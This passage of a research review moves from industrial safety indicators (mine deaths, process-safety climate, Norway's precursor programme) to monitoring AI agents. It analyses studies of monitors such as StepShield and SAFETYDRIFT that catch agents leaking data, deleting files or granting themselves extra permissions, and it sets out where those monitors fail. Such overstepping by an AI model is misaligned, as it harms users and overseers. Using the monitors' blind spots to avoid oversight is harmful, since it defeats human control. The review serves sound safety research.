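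Data on lost workdays fit this idea. After adjustment for hours worked, mines whose incidents led to an average of more than 10 lost or restricted days had 64% higher odds of a death the next year than mines that averaged none. Mines that averaged 1 to 3 days were no different from those that averaged none. An injury that keeps a miner off work for weeks probably involved more of the forces that can kill.

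Differences in hazard between mines may confound these results too. Yorio and Moore's main model adjusts for hours but not for the kind of mine. Roof falls happen underground, but nearly half the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel, usually from open pits. Part of the link between roof falls and deaths could therefore reflect underground mines being more dangerous than open pits. Ruling this out would require comparing underground mines with each other.

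Yorio and Moore also conclude that mines can expect fewer deaths, by an unknown proportion, if they reduce their less severe incidents. But they compared mines with different numbers of incidents and did not test what happens when a mine reduces its incidents. Preventing roof falls would very plausibly save lives, but the study's adjusted figures give little reason to expect the same from preventing the injuries in the middle two rows.

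### The same kind of hazard

Some accident research supports a narrower version of the common-cause hypothesis. In a 2015 paper in *Safety Science*, Linda Bellamy, a safety consultant in the Netherlands, explored how major accidents relate to fatal and non-fatal accidents at work. According to *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System* (Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues, 2016), she found that analysing everyday accidents can help prevent major ones, but only within the same type of hazard. This contradicts both Heinrich's broader claim and the view that personal safety and process safety are unrelated.

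A Dutch accident database shows why the type of hazard matters. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) sorts about 23,000 serious accidents into 36 types, such as falls from ladders, contact with moving machine parts, and explosions. Each type has its own set of barriers. An accident counted as serious if it killed, permanently injured or hospitalised someone. The researchers estimate that only 1% of Dutch work accidents are this serious.

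The other 99%, the minor accidents, more often involve falls on level ground and muscle strain. Among the serious accidents, falls on level ground accounted for only about 3% of victims and muscle strain for less than 1%, while moving machine parts accounted for 21%. An overall accident count would therefore mostly measure hazards that rarely do severe damage, as a refinery's injury rate does.

Progress against one hazard did not reliably bring progress against others, either. The number of people hurt in serious accidents fell by about 49 a year on average, and 9 of the 36 accident types accounted for 47 of those 49. Injuries from moving machine parts fell steeply, while the number of people trapped between objects, often by machinery, rose. Falls from scaffolds became less common, but falls from ladders showed no clear change. If one underlying level of safety determined how often every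 type of accident happened, such closely related types should have risen and fallen together more than they did.

Bellamy and colleagues assume that minor and serious accidents within a hazard type have the same causes, but they did not have detailed enough records of the minor ones to check. Other research is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite one study in which causes differed with severity and another, of British railways, in which near misses and accidents had similar causes. There is less data for a link within a hazard type than there is against a general link, but the narrower link has a clear rationale, because if the same barrier has to fail in both minor and serious accidents, a minor accident is evidence about that barrier.

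*Occupational Safety & Process Safety* (Clay, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes two accidents from the files of Britain's Health and Safety Executive that illustrate the difference. In one, a worker at a chemical plant broke a rib in a fall after apparently climbing through an unlocked hatch onto a roof. Although the accident happened among pipes and process equipment, it could have happened in any industry, and it offered no direct lesson for preventing a chemical release. In the other, two employees investigated a chlorine alarm without breathing equipment and inhaled the gas. Both were expected to recover fully. Investigators found that pumps and seals had failed, letting chlorine flow backwards through the water pipes to a tank that was open to the air. The operator had carried out several hazard studies, but none had identified this route. With more chlorine, the same route could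 have led to a much worse release.

These two accidents are similar by the usual measures, since both happened at chemical sites and caused injuries that healed, but only the second provides evidence about the risk of a toxic cloud. The operator argued that it would not have had to report the event without the injuries, but the regulator disagreed. In a third case, a whisky distillery lost about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol through a broken sight glass. An injury rate would have missed this event because nobody was hurt.

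Injury records can also mislead even when they cover the right hazard, because someone has to be nearby to get hurt. Clay and colleagues warn that such records could overstate the danger of equipment that people handle often, such as filters, and understate that of a remote bend in a pipe or an unstaffed gas station. Dunlop reports in *Beyond the Safety Triangle* that Andrew Hale, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, has proposed looking instead at the different scenarios and concentrating on incidents that could have become major ones.

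Heinrich's idea holds in a narrower form. Minor accidents can be warning signs of serious ones when both come about through the same mechanism, not merely in the same workplace. To apply this to a particular accident, one can ask what else would have had to go wrong for it to become a disaster. A roof fall in an empty tunnel might have been fatal if a miner had been standing there. But no small change in the circumstances would have turned the man's fall from the chemical plant's roof into a toxic cloud over the town.

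A single wrong merge by the invented company's AI agent is a warning sign that thousands of people's addresses could later be exposed, because the same bad rule and missing check could cause both.

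## Which safety indicators have predicted serious accidents when tested?

If minor accidents predict serious ones only when the two share a mechanism, a company could try measuring that mechanism directly, for example by checking whether its safeguards against deadly hazards are in place. Few researchers have tested whether such measurements predict serious accidents, partly because serious accidents are rare.

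*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It studied 31 utility and construction firms in the United States and Canada. The firms worked 361 million hours over 22 months and had 106 serious injuries, a category that covers deaths, near-deaths and permanent injuries.

### Controls on high-energy hazards

The study's main indicator is the high-energy control assessment. A trained assessor watches a crew work and lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of physical energy, such as a suspended load or a possible fall from over 4 feet. The score is the share of these hazards that have a "direct control". A direct control acts on the source of the energy, reduces it until a serious injury is no longer the most likely outcome, and still works if someone makes an unrelated mistake.

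Suppose a crew faces four such hazards. A harness protects a worker on a roof, and a lock keeps the power off while another worker repairs a cable. Both are direct controls, because they still work if the worker slips or loses concentration. The other two hazards are a reversing truck, guided by a colleague's hand signals, and a suspended load, with a line painted on the ground beneath it. The signals and the line are not direct controls, because they rely on people paying attention. The crew scores 2 out of 4, or 50%.

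The other indicator was the quality of the crew's safety briefing before a job. Assessors used a checklist of 15 items, such as whether the crew discussed controls for each hazard and whether everyone took part.

The assessors, mostly employees of the firms, carried out 999 assessments over three months in 2024. Bayona and colleagues then compared each firm's average scores with its injuries in the following four months, allowing for hours worked. The table gives the difference in later injuries that went with each extra percentage point on a score:

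| Later injuries | Direct controls | Briefing quality |
|---|---|---|
| First aid only | 2% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Medical treatment | 1% fewer | 1% more (not significant) |
| Job transfer or restricted work | 4% more | 3% fewer |
| Days away from work | 1% fewer | 1% more (not significant) |
| Deaths | 8% fewer | 4% fewer (not significant) |
| All serious injuries, including deaths | 3% fewer | 7% more |

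The most important result is that each extra point a firm scored on direct controls was associated with 3% fewer serious injuries for the same hours of work (p = 0.03). If this estimate is right, firms that score 10 points higher have about 26% fewer serious injuries. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 0.1% fewer per point, so the true link could be negligible.

This evidence is weaker than the total of 106 serious injuries suggests, because 18 of the 22 months came before the assessments. If serious injuries happened at a steady pace, only about 19 fell within the four-month follow-up. Also, only 23 of the 31 firms had usable scores for direct controls. With numbers this small, the result could have lost statistical significance if one or two injuries had happened at high-scoring firms instead of low-scoring ones. The link with deaths is based on four deaths at most.

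The table also contains 12 tests. If neither score were related to injuries, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about .004, and the result for serious injuries would not be significant at that threshold.

Nine of the 12 p-values were below .05, which is far too many for chance alone. But one of the smallest, about one in a billion, is for a link between better direct controls and *more* injuries that led to a job transfer or restricted work. Better controls are unlikely to cause such injuries. Perhaps firms with good controls are also more likely to find light duties for an injured worker. The statistical model treats any variation it does not explain as chance, so an unrelated difference between firms can produce a tiny p-value.

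The type of firm is one such difference. Utilities scored about 22 points higher than contractors, and the models of later injuries did not adjust for this. If contractors also do more dangerous work, part of the apparent benefit of direct controls comes from the type of work, much as the mix of industries distorted the comparison of chemical sites by injury rate. Firms with higher recordable injury rates in the previous 18 months also had lower scores, so a low score may partly identify firms that were already dangerous. The researchers did not test whether the score improved on a forecast based on the firm's past record.

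The result for briefings is harder to explain. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with more formal briefings may report serious injuries more fully. But fuller reporting should also increase the number of recorded first-aid cases, which are much easier to leave unrecorded. Firms with better briefings had fewer first-aid cases, and they also tended to have more direct controls. Only 19 firms had usable briefing scores, so chance or another difference between firms seems at least as likely an explanation. Either way, the study gives no reason to think a firm with excellent briefings is less likely to have a serious injury.

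Despite these problems, the study is better designed than most, because the researchers measured safeguards against deadly hazards first and counted serious injuries afterwards. Hallowell helped invent the high-energy control assessment, so a larger test by other researchers would be valuable.

### What employees think of safety

Surveys are a cheaper way to look for safety problems. Safety climate means employees' shared perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers usually measure it by averaging survey answers across a site.

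*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) analysed a 2007 process safety survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. It compared each site's survey answers with its incidents in the year before and the year after. The survey had 12 questions, some of them from the Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries.

Answers to two of the questions predicted later incidents. Sites where employees thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer small fires the next year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderate releases to the environment (−0.42). Sites where employees thought managers corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer of both (−0.34 and −0.29).

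These results are the best of 144 correlations in the study between survey answers and later incidents. Only 5 of the 144 were statistically significant, and about 7 would be expected by chance. All 5 are in the expected direction and come from just two questions, so they may not be due to chance, but a convincing test would have to predict that pattern in advance and find it in new data. The correlations are also not adjusted for how large each site was or how hazardous its processes were.

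The incidents were also fairly mild. The small fires each caused less than $10,000 of damage. Incidents in the company's most severe category, which included property damage above $150,000, were so rare that Payne and colleagues left them out. For the next most severe category of fires, good housekeeping had almost no correlation with the following year's count (−0.08), although those fires were also rare.

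*Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023) reports a similar study in 36 departments of an oil and gas company in the Middle East. The study compared a survey that began in late 2018 with 940 process-safety events between 2009 and 2020. The survey measured both process-safety climate and general safety climate, to test whether questions about process safety were more useful.

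Neither predicted events in 2019 or 2020. Departments with more events in 2010, 2011 and 2013 had better process-safety climate scores in 2018, the reverse of the correlation in the earlier study. Payne and colleagues suggest that managers made improvements in response to the events. If so, the survey measured how the company had reacted to past events, which is useful but doesn't predict future ones.

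General safety climate did not correlate significantly with events in any year. This is weak evidence that process-safety questions work better, because the two measures' correlations with events differed only slightly. In 2010, for example, the correlation was 0.38 for process-safety climate and 0.24 for general climate, and with 36 departments anything below about 0.33 is not significant. The two scores also correlated strongly with each other (0.73), so employees may not have distinguished between the two kinds of safety climate.

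The data had other weaknesses. Only 5 to 13 departments had any safety events in a given year, so the analysis may partly compare departments that handle hazardous processes with departments that don't. Staff also seem to have often recorded events under the department responsible for the underlying problem rather than the one where the event happened. The new survey also included the housekeeping question, but this time questions about safety talks before work accounted for most of the correlations.

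Surveys of safety climate have done better at predicting oil and gas leaks on offshore installations. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik and colleagues, 2011) covered 28 installations belonging to one company, with 2,188 survey respondents. Installations with a worse safety climate had more leaks over the next 12 months, and climate explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) also found significant correlations between climate and leaks on Norwegian installations, after several earlier attempts had been inconclusive. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues used far more data, 49,500 responses to eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, but found only "some support" for the idea that climate predicts leaks and spills.

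In the study of 28 installations, those with a worse climate also had more leaks in the 12 months *before* the survey. An installation with ageing pipes may leak every year, and its workers will notice. Their answers would then predict next year's leaks, but so would last year's leak count. To find out whether the survey improves the prediction, researchers would have to compare installations with similar leak records.

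An indicator that is linked to accidents across many installations may still be too weak to warn the managers of any one of them. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) looked back at three Norwegian installations that had come close to a major accident. A year beforehand, only one had a worse safety climate than the industry average. The changes over time were so small that managers might not have acted on them.

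### Precursors and barrier tests

A leak is a precursor to a disaster, so a survey that predicts leaks has not yet been shown to predict disasters. Norway still bases its national measure of offshore disaster risk on precursors, because disasters are too rare to measure that risk directly. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reviews the first 25 years of this programme, called RNNP, which Vinnem helped to develop.

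The programme began because unions and oil companies disagreed about whether offshore work was becoming more dangerous. Unions claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, and managers that it "had never been better". The authorities published the first report in 2001, and Vinnem writes that both sides quickly accepted its figures.

Havtil, the Norwegian regulator that runs the programme, counts events such as leaks of flammable gas or liquid, loss of control over a well, and ships colliding with an installation. Each event gets a weight equal to the number of deaths that could be expected to follow from it, given its severity and the type of installation. The indicator is then:

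major-hazard indicator = Σ (number of events of each kind × expected deaths per event) ÷ hours worked

In a hypothetical year with 50 million working hours, there are ten small leaks with a weight of 0.01 each and one large leak with a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 0.6 expected deaths, or 1.2 per 100 million hours. The large leak is one of 11 events but contributes 83% of the total. In an unweighted count, it would count the same as a small leak. Because a few severe events can make the weighted indicator jump from year to year, the reports also give a three-year average.

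The programme's figures improved greatly until about 2013 and have changed little since:

| | Early 2000s | 2012 or 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors per year | About 100 | Just under 40 | 26 |
| Oil and gas leaks above 0.1 kg per second, per year | About 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Serious injuries to individuals per year | About 50 | 23 | Rate similar to 2012 |

The low figures for 2023 may be due to chance. If the underlying average is seven leaks a year, about one year in six will have four or fewer. Havtil counted 34 precursors in 2025, excluding those involving helicopters, and described the level as stable since 2013. Vinnem suspects that the improvement stopped because companies cut costs after oil prices fell, but nobody has established this.

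These trends can't validate the indicator because there are too few major accidents to compare it with. Precursors, leaks and serious injuries to individuals all fell in the same years, so the national trend can't show which of them best tracks the risk of a disaster. The main argument for using precursors is that gas has to escape before it can explode. That is a good reason to expect a link, but it doesn't establish how many deaths a leak of a given size should represent.

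The programme also collects the results of tests on equipment meant to prevent or limit fires and explosions, since a leak has to get past these barriers before it becomes a disaster. Industry norms typically allow 1% to 2% of tests to fail. Leak counts and test results are more useful together. Suppose an installation has 10 leaks a year and the valve that should stop each leak fails 1% of the time. It can expect an uncontrolled leak once every ten years. If the number of leaks then halves but the valve's failure rate triples, the risk of an uncontrolled leak rises by 50%, to about one every seven years.

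In Norway, the share of barriers that fail more often than the norm has not changed in ten years, and Havtil reports significant differences between installations. Vinnem thinks tests of barriers such as valves and alarms could be used to compare individual companies, because these tests are much more common than precursors. Norway has only a few dozen precursors a year, which he considers too few to calculate the major-hazard indicator for each company.

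Near misses and emergency activations fall between tests and accidents. In *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance*, Forest (2012), who worked for the chemical company Celanese, set out to test whether such events correlate with process-safety incidents. Forest looked at near misses, as well as automatic shutdowns and relief-valve openings that responded to a real problem. Such an activation means the process has already moved outside its safe limits, so by Hopkins's reasoning it should be a better warning than a late inspection.

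Forest used a chi-square test, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a plant has five years of monthly records. Incidents follow 12 of the 30 months with the most activations, but only 5 of the other 30. If activations made no difference, we would expect about 8.5 in each group. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. *Correlating process safety leading indicators with performance* (Forest and Kessler, 2013) adds control charts, which help distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in performance.

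A plant can use this method to check its own indicators, but the method doesn't show that these indicators work everywhere. At a single plant, most of the incidents would probably be leaks, since few plants have enough fires or explosions for the test. Forest also treats leading indicators as predictive "by definition". That is risky because a company may call something a leading indicator and never check whether it predicts anything.

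Many indicators have never been tested even this way. In *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities*, Thorsen and Njå (2014) recommended 16 leading indicators, including maintenance backlogs, staff turnover and the number of safety devices that fail in tests, but did not compare them with later accidents. They chose the indicators using accident reports, earlier research and interviews with 12 people who managed installations or monitored their equipment. They judged the candidates by whether they were measurable, reliable, sensitive to change, easy to understand and hard to manipulate, and none fully met these criteria. An industry survey published by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, described companies as still "experimenting and discovering" which indicators are most useful.

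### What the better predictors share

Only a few of these studies compared an indicator with later serious harm. Yorio and Moore's study of US mines, described in the previous section, also did so, with deaths as the outcome.

| Study | Indicator | Later outcome | Did it predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayona and colleagues | Direct controls | Serious injuries and deaths | Yes, but from few injuries |
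| Bayona and colleagues | Briefing quality | Serious injuries and deaths | Yes, in the wrong direction |
| Yorio and Moore | Roof falls and other reportable events without injury | Deaths | Yes |
| Kvalheim and colleagues | Safety climate | Close calls with major accidents | In one case of three |
| Kongsvik and colleagues | Safety climate | Oil and gas leaks | Yes |
| Payne and colleagues, 2010 | Process-safety climate | Mild and moderate incidents | For 2 questions of 12 |
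| Payne and colleagues, 2023 | Process-safety climate | Process events, mostly not severe | No |

An indicator that predicts leaks may not predict explosions. If safety climate has a correlation of 0.5 with leaks, and leaks have a correlation of 0.5 with explosions, the correlation between climate and explosions could be anything from −0.5 to 1. For example, climate might predict mainly small leaks from neglected fittings, while explosions come mainly from rare mistakes during startup. An indicator that predicts precursors therefore needs a second test, or a strong argument about mechanism, before anyone uses it to forecast disasters.

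Of the indicators tested against serious outcomes, direct controls and reportable mine events have the best evidence, and both concern hazards that can kill. For example, an assessor might find people working under an unguarded load, or a mine operator might report a roof fall in an empty tunnel.

Both indicators also record the physical state of the workplace, whereas a briefing is an activity meant to improve it. The climate surveys slightly support this distinction. In the 2010 study, questions about housekeeping and whether problems got fixed, which employees could see for themselves, predicted incidents. A question about whether managers focused on process safety in their audits did not predict them. Payne and colleagues suspect that the average worker cannot judge whether all the process equipment is well maintained, but can tell at a glance whether a site is tidy.

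It also helps if the indicator occurs often enough to measure. Every shift on a building site has high-energy hazards to assess, and Bayona and colleagues recommend at least 15 assessments per firm within three months. In the mine study, events without an injury were far more common than deaths.

This pattern comes from comparing a handful of studies after their results were known, so it is a hypothesis about what makes a good indicator. It fits Hopkins's argument that companies should measure how well their barriers work.

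At the invented company, the nearest equivalent of a high-energy control assessment would be to sample the AI agent's most dangerous actions, such as payroll changes and outgoing emails, and record what share of them pass through a safeguard that works even when the agent is wrong. A permission check that the agent cannot change would count, but a written instruction to be careful with payroll would not, because an agent that misunderstands its task may also misapply the instruction. The company could calculate this share before any payroll incident happened.

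## When does detecting an agent's error sooner reduce the harm?

A permission check can stop a payroll mistake before any money moves. An alert often comes after the agent has made an error, when it can prevent only the harm still to come. The amount it can prevent depends on how the harm grows over time.

### How harm grows

Call the time-to-detect *D* and the further time needed for containment *R*. Together they make up the time-to-contain. If *H*(*t*) is the harm done by *t* minutes after the start of an incident, then:

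realised harm = *H*(*D* + *R*)

Suppose a better monitor cuts *D* from 60 minutes to 10, while *R* stays at 5. The agent can now do damage for 15 minutes instead of 65. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical incidents:

| Incident | *H*(*t*) | Harm after 65 minutes | Harm after 15 minutes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks 100 customer records a minute | 100*t* | 6,500 records | 1,500 records | 77% |
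| An agent's faulty setting spreads between computers, doubling every 5 minutes | 2^(*t*/5) | 8,192 computers | 8 computers | 99.9% |
| An agent deletes 5,000 files in its first step | 5,000 | 5,000 files | 5,000 files | 0% |

Time-to-detect falls by 83% in every row. For the leak, each minute saved protects another 100 records. For the spreading fault, every five minutes saved halves the damage, so the faster monitor prevents nearly all of it. For the deletion, even an alert after one minute would prevent none of the damage.

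Like the deletion, the leak is irreversible, but detecting it sooner can still protect the records that have not leaked yet. If the database held only 1,000 records, however, the leak would be over in 10 minutes, and the company would lose all of them with either monitor.

In this model, saving a minute in containment reduces harm as much as saving a minute in detection. If containing the leak took 60 minutes instead of 5, the better monitor would reduce the loss by 42%, from 12,000 records to 7,000, instead of by 77%. If containing the spreading fault took 10 minutes longer, the better monitor would leave 32 computers faulty instead of 8.

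The formula covers a single incident, but detecting one deletion may still help prevent the next. In the trials by Xiao and colleagues, described earlier, the coding agent's tasks fell into 25 risk categories, and the researchers considered the harm impossible to undo in 18 of them. That may be too many, since the 18 include flaws such as a badly chosen random seed, which a programmer could presumably fix. After each incident, their system also wrote a rule to block similar actions in future. This took about 49 seconds for the coding agent, and all 8 file deletions led to a rule that worked. If a thousand companies use the same agent, a rule written soon after the first deletion could protect most of the others, unless the agent makes the mistake everywhere at once.

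### The last step at which stopping helps

In many incidents, most of the harm happens at once, after several steps that look like ordinary work. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in a harmful run. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible. The boundary is the step that breaks the rules. The last preventable step is the last one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

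Suppose a company asks an agent to write a sales report. Its monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out.

| Step | What the agent tries to do | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Open the full customer list, although the report needs only totals | Signal |
| 6 | Copy the list into a public folder | Boundary |
| 9 | Email a link to the folder to 2,000 people | Last preventable step |

If nobody has found the folder by step 9, an alert at that step prevents the leak, but an alert at step 10 is too late. An operator whose alerts usually arrive at step 30 would therefore not prevent the leak by moving them to step 15. Moving them from step 10 to step 9 would prevent it, even though this shortens the time-to-detect by only one step.

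An alert can also come too early. At step 3 there is no visible reason to interrupt, and a monitor that interrupts anyway will also stop many harmless runs. Gu and colleagues therefore trained their monitor to let the agent continue before the signal, preferably ask the user a question between the signal and the boundary, and always stop the agent at the last preventable step. Across five benchmarks, the monitor's detection rate was 53 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, versus 46 points for the best open-source alternative. The monitor's timing depends on how well a language model placed the three landmarks in the training data.

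### A test of timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors raise the alarm close to the harmful step. Its dataset contains 9,429 runs of coding agents. Each harmful run is labelled with the first step at which the agent goes beyond its task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by leaking data, destroying files or giving itself extra permissions. The main results come from 216 of these runs, half of them harmful, covering types of incident not used to develop the monitors.

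They measured timing with an Early Intervention Rate:

Early Intervention Rate = harmful runs flagged at the first harmful step or up to 3 steps later ÷ all harmful runs flagged at any step

The denominator leaves out missed incidents. A monitor that flagged one harmful run in a hundred, at exactly the right step, would score a perfect 1. To find the share of all harmful runs that a monitor flags in time, the rate has to be multiplied by the detection rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The last column of this table does so:

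| Monitor | Detection rate | Clean runs flagged | Early Intervention Rate | Share of all harmful runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 categories of behavioural rule | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Text patterns, with unclear cases sent to a language model | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Language model (o4-mini) | 88% | 1% | 0.97 | 85% |

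The text patterns had a detection rate of 86%, but their timing was no better than chance, since a monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have had an Early Intervention Rate of 0.24. They matched code that appears throughout ordinary work, and on average their first alert came five steps before anything harmful happened. The multiplication also changes how the two language models compare. o4-mini had a clearly better Early Intervention Rate but missed more of the harmful runs, and both models flagged about 85% of the harmful runs in time.

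The Early Intervention Rate tests whether an alert points to the right moment, so it does not count alerts before the first harmful step as successes. This means it does not directly measure how much harm a monitor prevents. If an operator permanently shut down the agent at every alert, the patterns' premature alerts would have prevented harm too, but the operator would also have shut down 78% of the clean runs. If an engineer instead checked the flagged step, found nothing wrong and let the agent continue, the harm would still happen. The timing that the rate tests therefore matters most if a human checks the alert.

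The three-step window is also too long for some incidents. An alert that comes three steps after an agent deletes a database counts as early, but for a deletion even one step is too late. Felicia and colleagues tried other windows on a larger set of 1,278 runs. GPT-4.1-mini detected 62% of the harmful runs. It flagged 59% of those detected runs within three steps but only 34% within one, so it flagged about 21% of all harmful runs within one step.

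GPT-4.1-mini did much worse on this larger set than on the 216 runs. Its Early Intervention Rate was 0.59 instead of 0.89, and it flagged 36% of clean runs instead of 6%. The text patterns improved, flagging 19% of clean runs instead of 78%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more, because the larger one used the same incident templates that were used to develop the patterns. That explains why the patterns did better on the larger set, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the language model did worse, so the model's score of 0.89 is uncertain. The poor timing of the patterns is a firmer result, since they scored 0.23 on one set and 0.26 on the other.

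GPT-4o and Claude 3, models from 2024, wrote all 9,429 runs as scripts, with instructions to break the rules at a chosen step. None of the runs came from a real agent at work, and a real agent that misunderstands its task may go wrong more gradually, which would make the right moment to intervene harder to find. The scripts are also only 3 to 20 steps long, while agents now often work for hours. On the larger set, GPT-4.1-mini's Early Intervention Rate fell from 0.71 for runs of up to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 or more. However, newer language models would probably be better monitors than the ones tested.

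### Forecasting violations

Some monitors are designed to raise the alarm before the agent does anything wrong. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies sequences such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. Each step may look acceptable alone, but the sequence leaks data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level in 285 recorded runs. The monitor uses these frequencies to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alert if it exceeds a threshold.

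In a test on 72 further runs, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). On average, its alert came 3.7 steps before the violation. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 5% to 27%.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also looked for "points of no return", which they define as risk levels from which an agent has a more than 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In research and communication tasks, an agent reached one as soon as its risk was "mild". In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every risk level. The name is misleading because these probabilities assume that nobody interrupts the agent. An operator can still prevent the harm by stopping an agent at a point of no return, but not after the last preventable step as Gu and colleagues define it.

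These large differences between types of task raise the question of how much the monitor learns from watching the agent. The figures for all 357 runs suggest an answer:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent starts, regardless of what the agent then does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). These figures are almost the same as the monitor's, although they cover all the runs and the monitor's cover only the 72 in the test. The monitor has the type of task as an input, so most of its apparent ability to predict violations could come from that.

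A fair test would compare safe and harmful runs within one type of task. That can't be done with communication tasks, because every communication run violated the rules. It could be done with data-handling tasks, but only about 20 of the 72 test runs were of that type, and about 4 of those would have been safe.

The labels make this harder to interpret. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labelling method did not take into account what emails said, so an agent that read sensitive data and then sent an email usually counted as having violated the rules, even if it had removed all personal details. This may be one reason why every communication task ended in a violation. The labels may also understate how well the language model tested for comparison performed. It detected only 53% of violations, but some of those it missed may have been emails that were fine.

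*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer forecasting monitor that intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of harmful long runs. When it guarded agents live, on a different set of tasks, the safety rate was 73%. The 96.3% figure also needs a comparison with a rule that uses only the task type.

### Is the warning about the run or the task?

The same problem affects research on predicting whether an agent will fail at its task. An agent may fail without causing harm, or finish a report successfully and leak customer data in it. But this research draws on far more runs, and it tests whether an agent's early steps contain any useful warnings.

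Researchers usually score these predictions with AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent solved one task in 9 of 10 attempts and the other in 1 of 10. A predictor that rates every attempt at the harder task as riskier, using no information about the attempts themselves, scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task it scores only 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same rating.

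The problem was just as large in real data. Across 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only how often the same model failed each task scored 0.945, about as high as the best published monitors. Monitors that watched the first few steps scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when the researchers compared attempts at the same task by the same model. One published system scored up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so that score can only reflect the task.

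Warnings became somewhat clearer later in the run. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The score was lower for more capable models. In a comparison of 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. The models differ in more than capability, but if the pattern holds, early warnings from an agent's behaviour may become less useful as agents improve.

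Other studies have found early signs of failure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, predict failure before its behaviour does. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when an agent's tools return unreliable information, features of its first use of a tool help predict failure. However, either kind of signal could reflect the task rather than the particular attempt. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested internal activations on attempts at the same task, the average score was only about 0.51.

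Another possibility is to ask the agent how confident it is. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. The ratings predicted failure well at the end (0.85) but poorly halfway through (0.60). At the halfway point, flagging every run with confidence below 90 would have caught 96% of the failures. But 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the rule was barely better than flagging every run.

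Li and colleagues think this is because agents often abandon one line of search and try another, so low confidence in the old line means little. Confidence at the halfway point was more useful on coding tasks, where an agent's earlier actions change the files it works with later, with scores of 0.66 to 0.78. That is mildly encouraging, because agents that change things are the ones that can do damage. But these scores mix different tasks, so they may again partly reflect how hard each task was.

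Newer models are not consistently better at recognizing their own failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate. They were also better at telling their failures from their successes on customer-service tasks, but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

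Judging whether a proposed action is harmful may be much easier than predicting from the early steps that a run will go wrong. In the scripted runs of Felicia and colleagues, the language models often identified the harmful step itself. An agent about to email a customer list to a stranger gives a monitor more evidence than one that has only opened the list.

### What a faster alert needs

A faster alert reduces harm only if some of the harm is still to come and the operator can stop the agent before it happens. The gain is largest when harm grows quickly and detection takes up most of the time-to-contain. In the trials by Xiao and colleagues, the response took longer than detection. For the coding agent, detection took 7 seconds and the response about 10.5, so even instant detection would have shortened the total by only 40%. For the browser agent, whose response took 26 seconds, it would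 have shortened the total by 31%.

People must also be able to trust the alerts. The invented company has 20,000 harmless runs a month, so GPT-4.1-mini's 5.6% false-alarm rate on the smaller test set would mean 1,120 false alarms. Checking each one for 15 minutes would take engineers 280 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. Alerts would queue, and the extra wait could easily cancel out the benefit of a faster monitor.

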